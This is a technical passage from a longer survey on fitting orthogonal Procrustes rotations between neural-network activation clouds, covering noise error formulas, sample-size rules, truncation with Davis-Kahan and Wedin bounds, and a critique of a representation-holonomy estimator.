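Söderkvist's theorem also covers clouds that do not fit exactly. If the misfit before the change has norm γ, the denominator for changes in Y becomes √(l_{d−1} + l_d) − γ, because in the worst case the whole misfit lies in the last two directions. The theorem therefore requires γ to be smaller than √(l_{d−1} + l_d). This condition is reasonable in three dimensions, as in tracking the movement of a limb, but unrealistic for activations. Noise of variance ν² in every coordinate gives γ² ≈ ndν², and with equal variances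 l_{d−1} + l_d is 2nτ². The condition is then ν²/τ² < 2/d, so at d = 4,096 the ratio ν²/τ² must be below 0.05%.

### The expected error

Random noise causes a much smaller error than worst-case noise of the same size, because it spreads over all planes instead of concentrating in the weakest one. The first-order formula gives the average error.

1. The noise-free matrix XᵀXR has the eigenvalues lᵢ as its singular values. Its left singular vectors U are the principal directions of X, and its right singular vectors are V = RᵀU.
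2. Since E = XᵀN, the entry Fᵢⱼ is the dot product of the i-th column of XU and the j-th column of NV. The first has squared length lᵢ. The second consists of n independent noise values of variance ν², because rotating noise that is the same in all directions doesn't change its distribution. Fᵢⱼ therefore has variance ν²lᵢ.
3. Fᵢⱼ and Fⱼᵢ involve different columns of NV, so they are uncorrelated, and their difference has variance ν²(lᵢ + lⱼ).
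4. Dividing by (lᵢ + lⱼ)² gives Wᵢⱼ a variance of ν²/(lᵢ + lⱼ).

Each pair of directions appears twice in W, so the expected squared error of the fitted map R̂ is

E‖R̂ − R‖² ≈ 2ν² Σ_{i<j} 1/(lᵢ + lⱼ).

If the cloud has the same variance τ² in every direction, each lᵢ is nτ² and the sum becomes

d(d − 1)ν² / (2nτ²).

Published simulations support the formula, but they cover only low dimensions and equal variances. With equal variances, M/(nτ²) is R plus noise of variance σ² = ν²/(nτ²) in every entry. For 3-by-3 matrices of this form, Levinson and colleagues derived an expected squared error of 3σ², which is what the formula gives at d = 3. They checked it with 100,000 random trials at each noise level. Choy's simulations, with 5,000 samples per level, also match it closely when the noise is small.

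Xin Li, whose paper on undetermined directions came up earlier, reports a small test with actual pairs in three dimensions. The error fell by a factor of 7.4, from 0.089 with three pairs to 0.012 with 64, while an error proportional to 1/√n would fall only by a factor of 4.6. The fit with three pairs was probably unusually poor, because three random points often lie close to a plane or a line, which makes l₂ + l₃ small.

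The same calculation gives an expected squared error of ν² Σ_{j≠i} 1/(lᵢ + lⱼ) for the image of the i-th principal direction. This error is smaller for strong directions, but it cannot be much smaller than ν²(d − 1)/(lᵢ + l₁), because noise can turn a direction towards any of the d − 1 others. A probe or steering vector along a strong direction therefore transfers with less error than average, and one along a weak direction with more.

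### Comparison with least squares

The unconstrained alternative is the least-squares map (XᵀX)⁻¹M. Its expected squared error is ν²d Σ 1/lᵢ, or d²ν²/(nτ²) when the variances are equal. In the equal-variance case, the rotation's error is about half as large. It is never more than half, whatever the variances, because 1/(lᵢ + lⱼ) is at most a quarter of 1/lᵢ + 1/lⱼ.

The rotation's advantage over least squares grows if one direction is very weak. In the least-squares error, each lᵢ is a separate divisor, so a single tiny eigenvalue makes the error very large. In the rotation's error, the divisors are sums of eigenvalues, and every sum that includes the weak direction's eigenvalue also includes a large one. Geometrically, once the map has placed d − 1 perpendicular directions, the last is determined up to sign.

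Ren-Cang Li's earlier paper, *Relative Perturbation Bounds for the Unitary Polar Factor* (1994), explains why the weak directions add much less error than the general bound suggests. It bounds how far the polar factor moves when a matrix is multiplied by something close to the identity, and this bound doesn't depend on the matrix's singular values. Noise in Y changes the cross-covariance matrix in this way. If δ is the error of the least-squares map, the noisy matrix is XᵀX(R + δ), which equals M(I + Rᵀδ). For small noise, Li's theorem then bounds the error of the rotation by √2 times the error of the least-squares map.

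The table compares these quantities at d = 64 for three clouds. The entries are expected squared errors, or the corresponding squared bounds, for small noise, in units of ν²/(nτ²), where τ² is the variance of the strong directions.

| Variances of the cloud | Rotation | Least squares | Bound from the 1994 theorem | Bound from the 1995 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 equal to τ² | 2,016 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
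| 63 equal to τ², one a hundredth of it | 2,078 | 10,432 | 20,864 | 40 million |
| 32 equal to τ², 32 a hundredth of it | 52,124 | 206,848 | 413,696 | 21 million |

One weak direction raises the rotation's error by only 3%, but 32 weak directions raise it 26-fold because noise can rotate them into one another.

These figures measure the map itself. If we care about predictions, the weak directions matter less, since activations have only small components along them. The squared error of the predictions on the fitting inputs is ‖X(R̂ − R)‖², which weights Wᵢⱼ² by lᵢ. For each pair of directions, the expected contribution is

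lᵢ · ν²/(lᵢ + lⱼ) + lⱼ · ν²/(lᵢ + lⱼ) = ν².

The eigenvalues cancel, so the total error is ν²d(d − 1)/2 for any spectrum. For least squares it is ν²d². In both cases the error is ν² times the number of free parameters in the map.

For a new activation drawn from the same distribution, error in the fitted rotation adds about ν²d(d − 1)/(2n) to the average squared prediction error. Noise in the target contributes an unavoidable dν², so the fitted rotation increases the error by a fraction of about (d − 1)/(2n), or about 10% at five pairs per dimension. Least squares adds at least twice as much.

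Counting parameters also gives an estimate of the noise variance ν². Fitting the rotation lowers the misfit on the fitting pairs by ν² for each free parameter, and centring lowers it by another dν². The misfit therefore averages dν²(n − 1 − (d − 1)/2), so dividing it by d(n − 1 − (d − 1)/2) estimates ν². At five pairs per dimension, dividing by nd instead gives an estimate about 10% too low.

### Noise in both clouds

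So far only Y has been noisy. In practice neither network's geometry is an exact copy of the other's, so it is more realistic to treat both clouds as noisy versions of a common cloud Z. Let X = Z + N_X and Y = ZR + N_Y, with noise variances ν_X² and ν_Y².

Least squares is then biased towards zero. The noise in X adds to its variance in every direction, so the expected value of XᵀX is ZᵀZ + nν_X²I. The expected value of XᵀY is still ZᵀZR, because the noise in each cloud is unrelated to everything in the other. Least squares multiplies XᵀY by the inverse of XᵀX, so the extra term shrinks its map. If Z has the same variance τ² in every direction, the shrinkage factor is τ²/(τ² + ν_X²), or two thirds when ν_X² is half of τ², however much data there is.

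The Procrustes solution depends only on M, and the expected M has R as its polar factor, so the fitted rotation approaches R as the number of pairs grows. This still holds if the noise in X is larger in some directions than in others. It fails if the noise in the two clouds is correlated, for example because both networks respond to the same irrelevant feature of a prompt. The correlation then adds a term to the expected M, and nothing in the data distinguishes that term from signal.

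The shrinkage of least squares is appropriate for predicting Y from equally noisy activations, because part of each activation is noise that should not be carried over, but it is a flaw when the goal is to recover the relation between the two coordinate systems, for example to move a steering vector between them.

Noise in X also makes the rotation less precise. With equal variances, the same calculation as before gives an expected squared error of

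(d(d − 1)/(2n)) × (ν_X²/τ² + ν_Y²/τ² + ν_X²ν_Y²/τ⁴).

If each cloud's noise variance is half of τ², the last factor is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, compared with 0.5 when only Y is noisy.

### How many pairs are enough?

An orthogonal d-by-d matrix has a squared norm of d, so a natural measure of accuracy is the relative squared error ‖R̂ − R‖²/d. A value of 0.05 means that the map sends a vector in a random direction to a point about 0.22 of its length away from where it should land, an error of about 13 degrees. Setting the expected relative error equal to a tolerance t and solving for n gives

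n ≈ (d − 1)ν² / (2tτ²).

This agrees with Xin Li's derivation, which gives growth proportional to dν², up to a constant factor. The next table uses t = 0.05 and a noise variance of half the activation variance.

| Dimensions | Rotation, noise in Y only | Least squares, noise in Y only | Rotation, noise in both clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 315 | 640 | 788 |
| 1,024 | 5,115 | 10,240 | 12,788 |
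| 4,096 | 20,475 | 40,960 | 51,188 |

At the full width of Llama-3.1-8B, about 20,500 pairs are needed even when only one cloud is noisy. If truncation reduces the clouds to 64 dimensions, about 315 are enough. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the dimension d, because the number of parameters grows as d² and each pair supplies d numbers. Halving the tolerance doubles the number of pairs needed.

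The rule rests on several assumptions, which real activations meet only in part.

- The true relation is an orthogonal map. If it is a general linear map A, the fitted rotation approaches the polar factor of XᵀXA as n grows. It never reaches A, and for a different set of inputs it approaches a different rotation. The formula counts only the error from noise and leaves out this misfit.
- The noise has the same variance in every direction and is independent of X. Real noise probably concentrates in some directions, as the activations do.
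- The cloud has equal variances. For an uneven one, the number of pairs that the formula gives still holds for predictions, with ν²/τ² replaced by the ratio of total noise variance to total activation variance. An accurate map in all directions takes more.
- The noise is small enough for the first-order formula. A random orthogonal map has an average squared distance of 2d from R, so any relative error near 2 means that the data have determined nothing.

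The last assumption needs checking because the noise in the table is not tiny. With 20,475 pairs at d = 4,096, the largest singular value of the noise in M is about 0.63 times that of the signal. The formula is still a good guide, because the next term in the expansion cancels for large d when the variances are equal. Sampling has a larger effect. If the activations are a random sample, the eigenvalues of XᵀX spread out around nτ² even when the true variances are equal. At five pairs per dimension, this raises the expected error by roughly a tenth, from 0.05 to about 0.055.

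The rule also fails if it gives fewer than d pairs or only slightly more. With noise of 1% of the activation variance and d = 4,096, it would give about 410 pairs, which would leave more than 3,600 dimensions undetermined.

At the other extreme, enough noise makes the problem impossible for any method. *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime* (2019) proves this for the choice between a map Q and its negative −Q. Given a fixed cloud and enough noise, every test picks the wrong one nearly half of the time. Telling the two apart is an easy task, since they send every point to opposite places. With n pairs, it becomes hard only when ν is comparable to τ√(nd), and a fitted rotation becomes useless at much lower noise.

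### A bound on the misfit

The results above compare a fitted map with a true one, while Arias-Castro and colleagues ask whether any good rotation exists. Their bound compares XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the matrices of dot products within each cloud, which stay the same when the cloud is rotated. If the two matrices are equal, some orthogonal map carries X exactly onto Y.

The theorem covers the case in which they are only nearly equal. Let X⁺ be the pseudo-inverse of X, the matrix that undoes X as far as possible. Its largest singular value, ‖X⁺‖, is one over the smallest singular value of X, or 1/√l_d. If X has full column rank and

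‖YYᵀ − XXᵀ‖ ≤ l_d/2,

then the best orthogonal map leaves a misfit of at most

(1 + √2) ‖X⁺‖ ‖YYᵀ − XXᵀ‖.

The result holds for the Frobenius norm, the operator norm and the family of norms between them, provided the misfit and the difference of the dot-product matrices are measured in the same norm. To prove it, Arias-Castro and colleagues take the unpenalised least-squares map, X⁺Y, and show that the misfit of its polar factor obeys the bound. The best rotation's misfit can be no larger, so it obeys the bound too.

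The bound depends on the weakest direction because dot products scale with the square of length. Take two clouds that agree except along their last direction, where X has singular value a and Y has √(a² + 0.01). Their dot-product matrices differ by 0.01 whatever a is, but the best misfit is √(a² + 0.01) − a, which is 0.005 for a = 1, 0.024 for a = 0.2 and 0.1 for a = 0. The same difference in dot products can therefore correspond to a misfit 20 times as large when the direction is weak. Arias-Castro and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the factor ‖X⁺‖ cannot be removed from the bound.

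A map with a small misfit can still be far from the true map. Suppose that the true map matches two clouds exactly, and we reverse its weakest direction. The misfit rises only to 2√l_d, which is small if the cloud hardly varies along that direction, but the two maps are a distance of 2 apart. In general, two orthogonal maps with misfits r₁ and r₂ can differ by up to (r₁ + r₂)/√l_d. Turning a bound on the misfit into a bound on the map therefore requires dividing by √l_d a second time.

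The theorem's condition is also too strict for noisy activations. With Y = XR + N and equal variances, the Frobenius norm of YYᵀ − XXᵀ is at least about nτν√(2d) when the noise is small. The condition then requires ν²/τ² to be below 1/(8d), which is 0.003% at d = 4,096. Without the condition, a version of the bound still holds, but its main term grows with the square root of the norm of the difference instead of the norm itself.

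The theorem is better suited to problems with few dimensions and small errors, such as reconstructing the positions of points from their distances. *Minimax Optimality of Classical Scaling Under General Noise Conditions* (Vishwanath and Arias-Castro, 2025) builds on it to analyse classical scaling, the standard method for that task. The paper shows that the method's typical error per point shrinks as 1/√n, and that no other method has a faster worst-case rate.

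### Aligning many clouds at once

With more than two networks, one can fit every cloud to a shared average instead of fitting the clouds in pairs. Finding the best set of rotations is then much harder, and no efficient method is known that always succeeds. Ling (2021), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Generalized Orthogonal Procrustes Problem via Generalized Power Method*, analyses a practical approach for clouds that are noisy, rotated copies of one unknown cloud:

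1. Place the clouds' coordinates side by side, compute the leading d singular directions of the combined matrix, and round each cloud's block to the nearest orthogonal matrix. This gives a starting rotation for every cloud.
2. Rotate all the clouds with their current rotations and average them.
3. Fit each cloud to the average with the ordinary Procrustes solution, and repeat from step 2.

Ling proves that this method converges to the best solution if the noise is below a threshold. The errors of the resulting rotations are within a factor of the dimension d, times a logarithm, of the smallest that any method could achieve. This gap is large when d is in the thousands. The noise threshold is probably too strict, since earlier simulations suggest that the method tolerates about √d times as much noise.

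*Optimal Orthogonal Group Synchronization and Rotation Group Synchronization* (2021) studies the related problem of recovering many orthogonal matrices from noisy measurements of their relative rotations, and proves a lower bound on the average error of any method. The proof adds up the difficulty of estimating each relative rotation when all the other matrices are known.

The formula for two noisy clouds suggests how much a shared average can help. When the noise in each cloud has half the variance of the activations, the factor for fitting one cloud to another is 1.25. Averaging many clouds removes almost all the noise from the average, so the factor for fitting one cloud to the average falls to 0.5. A map from one network to another through the average combines the errors of two such fits, which gives a factor of about 1.0. Aligning many networks together therefore reduces the number of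 pairs needed to map one network to another by about a fifth, and by more only when the individual clouds are noisier.

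## What does keeping only a few directions buy, and what do Davis-Kahan and Wedin guarantee?

The number of pairs needed to fit a rotation grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so working in fewer dimensions can reduce the number of pairs needed. Truncation projects each cloud onto q leading directions and fits the rotation there. This means estimating the directions as well as the rotation. Theorems by Davis and Kahan (1970) and Wedin (1972) bound the error in the estimated directions.

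### The truncated fit

1. Centre both clouds with the means of the fitting pairs.
2. Choose the directions. One option is to take the q principal directions of each cloud separately, as the columns of two d-by-q matrices B_X and B_Y. The other is to stack the clouds into one matrix with 2n rows and use its q leading right singular vectors as a single basis B for both.
3. Project the clouds to get the n-by-q matrices XB_X and YB_Y.
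4. Solve the ordinary Procrustes problem for these small clouds. Decompose the q-by-q matrix (XB_X)ᵀ(YB_Y) into U S Vᵀ and set R_q = UVᵀ.
5. Lift the result back to d dimensions with R = B_X R_q B_Yᵀ.

The lifted map is a partial isometry, so it sends every vector orthogonal to the chosen subspace to zero. With a single basis B, adding I − BBᵀ leaves those vectors unchanged and makes the whole map orthogonal. With two bases, making the map orthogonal requires one of the completions described earlier for directions the pairs don't determine.

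A stacked basis makes sense only if the two clouds share a coordinate system, as they do for one layer under two conditions. Clouds from two separately trained networks need separate bases. Suppose that X varies only along the first axis and that Y, an exact rotation of X, varies only along the second. The stacked cloud varies equally along both axes, so with q = 1 the method keeps an arbitrary direction in their plane and loses variance from at least one cloud. A single basis may need 2q directions to capture the variance that two separate bases capture with q each.

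One can also keep the q leading singular vectors of M instead of the principal directions, which gives the map U_qV_qᵀ. This favours directions in which the clouds vary together, whereas a principal direction of X may have no counterpart in Y. However, computing M requires paired activations.

### What the cut gains and loses

Inside the subspace, the earlier error formulas hold with q in place of d. If the variances are equal, the relative squared error of the rotation is (q − 1)ν²/(2nτ²), so halving q roughly halves it. With 500 pairs and a noise variance half the activation variance, the error is about 3% for q = 64 and 6% for q = 128. Truncation also lowers the shape similarity that unrelated clouds reach by chance. For evenly spread clouds and 500 pairs, it is 0.97 in 4,096 dimensions and about 0.30 in 64.

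These figures assume that the directions are known. Specifying a 64-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space takes 64 × 4,032 = 258,048 numbers per cloud, compared with 2,016 for the rotation inside it. Truncation still helps, because the principal directions can be estimated from unpaired activations, which are plentiful.

Suppose that Y is a rotated copy of X plus noise, and let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal direction. If the map keeps only the first q principal directions and sends the rest to zero, the prediction error includes all the variance in the discarded directions. Keeping one more direction removes λ_{q+1} from that error but adds about qν²/n of error in the rotation, so it is worthwhile when λ_{q+1} exceeds qν²/n.

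Suppose a cloud in 2,048 dimensions has variance λᵢ = 1/i in its i-th direction, for a total variance of 8.2. There are 500 pairs, and the noise in every coordinate has variance 0.01, the same as the cloud's variance in its hundredth direction.

| Directions kept | Variance outside | Error from the fitted rotation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.14 | 0.01 | 4.15 |
| 100 | 3.01 | 0.10 | 3.11 |
| 224 | 2.21 | 0.50 | 2.71 |
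| 499 | 1.41 | 2.49 | 3.90 |

The best number of directions to keep is about 224. The table uses the first-order error formula and assumes known directions, so its last rows are only rough. The sum changes little between 200 and 250 directions, so there is no need to find the exact optimum.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of what a user wants to keep. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) studied the activations of BERT-base, a language model with 768 dimensions. The eight leading directions held 38% to 46% of the variance. On the most favourable classification task, they held 84% of the spread between the classes' mean activations, where eight random directions would hold about 1%. On other tasks the share was lower. Before moving a probe or a steering vector with a truncated map, a user should check how much of its length lies inside the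 subspace, because the map deletes the rest.

### Choosing q

The direct way to choose q is to fit the truncated map for several values, keep the one that predicts held-out pairs best, and score that map on a third set. The comparison must use the full target activations. Scoring only inside the kept subspace favours a small q, because one strong direction is easy to match and the score leaves out whatever the map discarded.

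Chandak and Yun (2026), in *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, propose a method that needs only one cloud. They split the inputs into halves and compute D leading directions from one half, where D is a generous upper limit, and k leading directions from the other. The squared distance between the two subspaces is

D + k − 2 × (sum of the squared overlaps between the two sets of directions).

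Each added direction raises the distance by 1 and lowers it by twice the share of its squared length that lies in the reference subspace. Directions that reflect real structure reappear in both halves, while noise directions are nearly perpendicular between halves, so the distance starts to rise once k is large enough to include noise directions. Chandak and Yun keep the reference subspace's dimension D fixed because two subspaces of dimension k would have distance zero at k = 0, so k = 0 would always minimize the distance.

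Their theory assumes that a few variances stand out from a flat floor of 1 and that the ratio γ = d/n stays fixed as both numbers grow. A full sample can then detect a direction if its variance exceeds 1 + √γ, while a half-sample needs a variance above 1 + √(2γ). With 2,048 dimensions and 512 inputs, the thresholds are 3 and 3.83. The two subspaces agree best when the sample is split into equal halves. The plain criterion is stricter than the detection threshold, so Chandak and Yun add an adjustable reduction in the penalty for each direction. In a simulated example with 100 samples, 1,000 dimensions and 15 true directions, the plot of eigenvalues showed no clear break. The criterion chose 12 directions, and a variant with a different distance chose 14.

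For activation clouds, this method can suggest a range for q but shouldn't replace held-out pairs. Real variances often decline smoothly, without a flat floor to define a true number of directions. A direction can also be perfectly reproducible in one network and have no counterpart in the other.

### The Davis-Kahan theorem

We estimate the ideal directions, which come from the true covariance Σ, using a sample covariance matrix Σ̂. Let V and V̂ be d-by-q matrices whose columns are the q leading eigenvectors of Σ and Σ̂. The singular values of V̂ᵀV are the cosines of the q principal angles between the two subspaces. For two planes in ordinary space, one principal angle is zero, because the planes share a line, and the other is the tilt between them. Let ‖sin Θ‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles. It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √q if they are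 perpendicular.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove that

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2 min(√q ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖) / (λ_q − λ_{q+1}).

Here ‖·‖_op is the operator norm, ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of Σ. The denominator is the spectral gap, the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. The usual form of the 1970 theorem has no factor 2, but its gap mixes true eigenvalues with sample ones, so the sample eigenvalues have to be bounded separately.

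The proof takes three steps:

1. The sample eigenvectors satisfy Σ̂V̂ = V̂Λ̂, where Λ̂ holds the sample eigenvalues. Replace Σ̂ by Σ and Λ̂ by the true eigenvalues Λ. The equation now fails by V̂Λ − ΣV̂. Each replacement contributes at most √q ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op, because no eigenvalue moves further than the operator norm of the change.
2. Consider the part of this failure that points along a dropped eigenvector i, for the kept direction j. It equals (λⱼ − λᵢ) times the overlap between the true eigenvector i and the sample eigenvector j. Every such difference is at least the spectral gap.
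3. The squares of these overlaps sum to ‖sin Θ‖². Dividing by the gap gives the bound.

Yu and colleagues show that the constant cannot be smaller. Suppose the kept eigenvalues are 3 and the dropped ones are 1, so the gap is 2. A change of size 1, half the gap, can bring all the eigenvalues to 2, and a slightly larger change can reverse their order, which makes the sample subspace perpendicular to the true one. The bound then almost holds with equality.

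The theorem also guarantees that some q-by-q orthogonal matrix O brings V̂ close to V, with ‖V̂O − V‖ at most √2 times the bound above. The best such O is a Procrustes solution.

### A guarantee that is empty

To use the theorem, we need the size of ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, show that for Gaussian data its average is, up to constant factors,

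λ₁ max(√(r/n), r/n),

where r is the effective dimension, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. The full dimension d does not appear. An older bound has d in place of r, which is accurate only if the variances are about equal.

The cloud with λᵢ = 1/i has 2,048 dimensions but an effective dimension of only 8.2. With 500 samples and the constant set to 1, the typical error in the covariance matrix is √(8.2/500) ≈ 0.128. The older formula would give 4.1, 32 times as large.

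Now keep q = 32 directions. The spectral gap is 1/32 − 1/33, or about 0.00095. Dividing the Davis-Kahan bound by √q turns it into a bound on the root-mean-square sine of the 32 principal angles:

2 × 0.128 / 0.00095 ≈ 270.

A sine cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Bringing this bound below 1 would take about 37 million samples. With 500 samples, the bound is informative only at q = 1, where the gap is 0.5 and the bound is 0.51. At q = 2, the bound is 1.5.

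Real activations do show the dependence on effective dimension, at least qualitatively. Subedi and colleagues estimated principal directions of BERT-base activations from small samples of news articles and film reviews, and compared them with directions from the full training sets. The estimates were stable when there were many samples per dimension and deteriorated quickly at around ten dimensions per sample, or about 77 samples. They note that the point of deterioration depends on the spectrum as well as on the ratio of dimensions to samples.

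*A Subsampled Davis-Kahan Bound for Large-Scale Eigenspace Estimation* (Qing, 2026) keeps each column of the sample matrix with probability α and uses the leading left singular vectors of what remains. Computation falls in proportion to α, but the bound grows as 1/√α, so keeping a quarter as many columns doubles the bound. The theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank exactly q and requires α to be at least 16 q ln(d)/d. Since α cannot exceed 1, q can be at most 30 at d = 4,096. A full decomposition at that width takes little compute, so subsampling offers little for most activation clouds.

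### Why truncation can work anyway

The bound is large because sampling error easily mixes the 32nd direction with the 33rd. Their variances are 0.0313 and 0.0303, so a subspace containing either one reconstructs the cloud almost equally well.

We can estimate both effects for the example. For Gaussian data, a limit formula in Chandak and Yun's paper implies that the kept direction j and the dropped direction k contribute about

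λⱼλₖ / (n(λⱼ − λₖ)²)

to the sum of squared sines. Adding this up over all pairs with j ≤ 32 and k > 32 gives about 13, out of a possible 32. That is an overestimate, since the pair (32, 33) alone contributes 2.1, more than a squared sine can be. Still, the sample subspace clearly differs a lot from the true one.

Swapping direction j for direction k loses only λⱼ − λₖ of variance. Multiplying each contribution by this difference cancels one factor of it in the denominator. With λᵢ = 1/i, each term becomes 1/(n(k − j)), and the total is 164/500 ≈ 0.33. The best 32 directions hold a variance of 4.06, so the sample directions lose about 8% of it.

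Reiss and Wahl (2016), in *Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA*, turn this argument into theorems about principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding leading directions. They write the variance lost as a sum over wrongly included and wrongly excluded directions, each weighted by how far its eigenvalue lies from a threshold between λ_q and λ_{q+1}. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the loss is zero, although the true leading subspace is not defined.

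Their bounds stay finite as the gap closes, but they can be loose. The simplest one gives a loss of at most 4.15 in the example, slightly more than the 4.06 there is to lose. More refined bounds in the same paper cap each direction's contribution at the difference in eigenvalues. They follow the true loss much better when the gap is small, but they contain large constants.

Pairing the clouds also helps because both sample covariances come from the same inputs. If Y is an exact rotation of X, its sample covariance is the same rotation of X's. If sampling error mixes directions 32 and 33 in X, it therefore mixes them in the same way in Y. Only noise that the clouds don't share can keep the two subspaces from matching under the rotation. Computing the two bases from different inputs removes this advantage.

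Directions with nearly equal variance can still differ in importance, however. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives the principal directions of word vectors for a taxonomy of living things. The second direction separates plants from animals. The third and fourth have exactly equal eigenvalues in the theory, and together they separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. A cut at q = 3 would keep an arbitrary mixture of those two distinctions. The cut would lose the same variance whichever mixture it kept, but a probe for "bird or fish" might work with one mixture and fail with another. Nava and Wyart found similar patterns in word vectors learned by word2vec and in the output word vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. To avoid splitting such a pair, it is safer to cut at a visible drop in the spectrum, if there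 is one.

### Wedin's theorem

The Davis-Kahan theorem applies to symmetric matrices such as covariances. The cross-covariance matrix M is not symmetric and has separate left and right singular vectors. Wedin's theorem covers both sets, so it is the relevant result when keeping only the leading singular vectors of M.

Let M be the noise-free matrix with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and let U_q and V_q hold its q leading left and right singular vectors. Let Û_q and V̂_q be their counterparts for M + E. In the version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), if ‖E‖_op is smaller than s_q − s_{q+1}, the distances from Û_q to U_q and from V̂_q to V_q are both at most

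√2 max(‖EᵀU_q‖_op, ‖EV_q‖_op) / (s_q − s_{q+1} − ‖E‖_op).

Each distance is the operator norm of the difference between the two bases after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. The numerator includes only the part of the noise that acts on the kept directions. The denominator is the gap at the cut minus the amount by which the noise could shrink it.

The condition is hard to meet. For the example cloud with 500 pairs and noise of variance 0.01, the gap in M at q = 32 is 500 × 0.00095 ≈ 0.47, while the operator norm of the noise XᵀN is about 100. The noise norm is about 200 times the gap, so the theorem does not apply.

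Yu and colleagues give a version without this condition. Its denominator is s_q² − s_{q+1}², and its numerator contains the largest singular value s₁. If the singular values fall as 1/i, the bound is about 32 times looser at q = 32 than the same bound with the plain gap.

Other bounds are tighter in particular settings. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) bounds the left and right subspaces separately, while Wedin's theorem gives one bound for both. Separate bounds are useful when the two networks have different widths. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) assumes random noise, which is less harmful than worst-case noise, and improves on Wedin's bound most when the gap is much smaller than the singular values, as in the example.

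All these theorems concern the choice of subspace. They need a gap between the singular values kept and those dropped, but place no other condition on the singular values. The error in the rotation inside the subspace depends instead on sums of singular values, so a bound that also uses gaps for the rotation will be far too loose, as the next case shows.

### A test case: representation holonomy

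Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, who fit rotations along a small closed loop of inputs, combine truncation with both kinds of bound. They divide their twist score, the representation holonomy, by its maximum of 2√d, so it lies between 0 and 1. They estimate it as follows:

1. Collect a pool of 2,048 activations and rescale it so that its variance is roughly even.
2. Draw a circle of 12 points around a test image, in a plane fitted to its 512 nearest training images.
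3. For each pair of neighbouring points on the circle, find the k pool activations closest to their midpoint and subtract a weighted centre.
4. Take the q leading directions of the stacked clouds, fit a q-by-q rotation, and lift it with BR_qBᵀ + (I − BBᵀ).
5. Multiply the 12 lifted rotations.

Typical settings are k = 128 and q = 64 for a network that reads handwritten digits and has 512 dimensions per layer.

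**The bound on the rotation.** Their first lemma bounds the distance between the Procrustes solutions for a q-by-q matrix M and for M + E by 4√q ‖E‖_op / gap, where the gap is the smallest difference between consecutive singular values of M. The proof bounds the errors in U and V separately and adds the bounds, so it ignores how those errors cancel in UVᵀ.

Suppose q = 64, all the singular values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and ‖E‖_op = 0.01. The smallest gap is then at most 0.2/63 ≈ 0.0032, so the lemma's bound is at least 100. That is uninformative, because no two orthogonal maps in 64 dimensions differ by more than 16. Ren-Cang Li's 1995 theorem, which divides by a sum of singular values, gives a bound of 0.09. If two singular values are exactly equal, the lemma's bound is infinite even though the rotation remains stable. This estimator's first step evens out the variance, which pushes the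 singular values together and makes the lemma's bound worse.

The lemma also mishandles reflections. It corrects the determinant of only one of the two maps, and according to a remark, the bound covers the difference. But for M = diag(2, −1) and E = 0, the bound is 0, while the uncorrected map diag(1, −1) and the corrected map, the identity, are a distance of 2 apart.

The second lemma bounds the effect of truncation by comparing the lifted map with the best rotation in all d dimensions. The bound has two terms. The first is proportional to ‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖_op divided by the gap at the cut. The second is the Frobenius norm of the projection onto the discarded directions, which is always √(d − q), so more data cannot reduce it. At d = 512 and q = 64 this second term is 21.2, while the largest possible distance between two orthogonal maps is 45.3 and two random ones typically differ by 32. Adding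 it up over 12 steps, as the paper does for a loop, gives 254.

The bound does not hold in general. Let the principal directions of X be the coordinate axes, and let Y be X with the signs of its 448 weakest coordinates flipped, which is a rotation. The two covariance matrices are identical, so the first term is zero and the lemma gives an error of at most 21.2. The two clouds are also identical in the 64 strongest directions, so the truncated fit returns the identity there and leaves the rest unrotated. The true map flips the rest, so the actual error is 2√448 ≈ 42.3.

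The main text has a different truncation term, the square root of the discarded variance divided by the last kept eigenvalue. This term shrinks with the discarded variance, but the bound still fails in the same example, because reversing 448 directions changes the map by 42.3 however little the cloud varies along them. A bound on prediction error would be sounder. In the example, the summed squared prediction error is four times the discarded part of ‖X‖², which is small if little variance lies outside the kept directions.

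As with reflections, the paper's stability experiments cannot settle whether truncation is harmless, because the estimator as written fits each cloud to itself. Most of the reported scores are close to those from cases where the true score must be zero. On the first hidden layer of the digit network, the score at a loop radius of 0.10 was 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. A loop of radius zero gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ in a similar network, and an appendix table gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for a network without nonlinearities. Rounding in single-precision arithmetic produces errors of about this size.

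Sevetlidis and Pavlidis varied k over 96, 128 and 192 and q over 32, 64 and 96, and describe the result as stable because the score changed by less than 10⁻⁶. But the score varied by a factor of about two, from 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. Some larger scores, such as 3 × 10⁻⁴ for a small image network with pooling layers, are well above the floor, but the estimator as written does not explain them either.

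Choosing separate neighbours for the two ends of each step raised the score sharply, to 0.222. The two clouds then differ, but their rows no longer match, because the fifth neighbour of one point has no relation to the fifth neighbour of the next. The Procrustes method needs true pairs, so that score mostly reflects the mismatch. A better test would pass the same neighbouring images through the network at both ends of the step, each shifted by the same small change in the input, and then vary q.

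## How close to rotations are the maps between real models?

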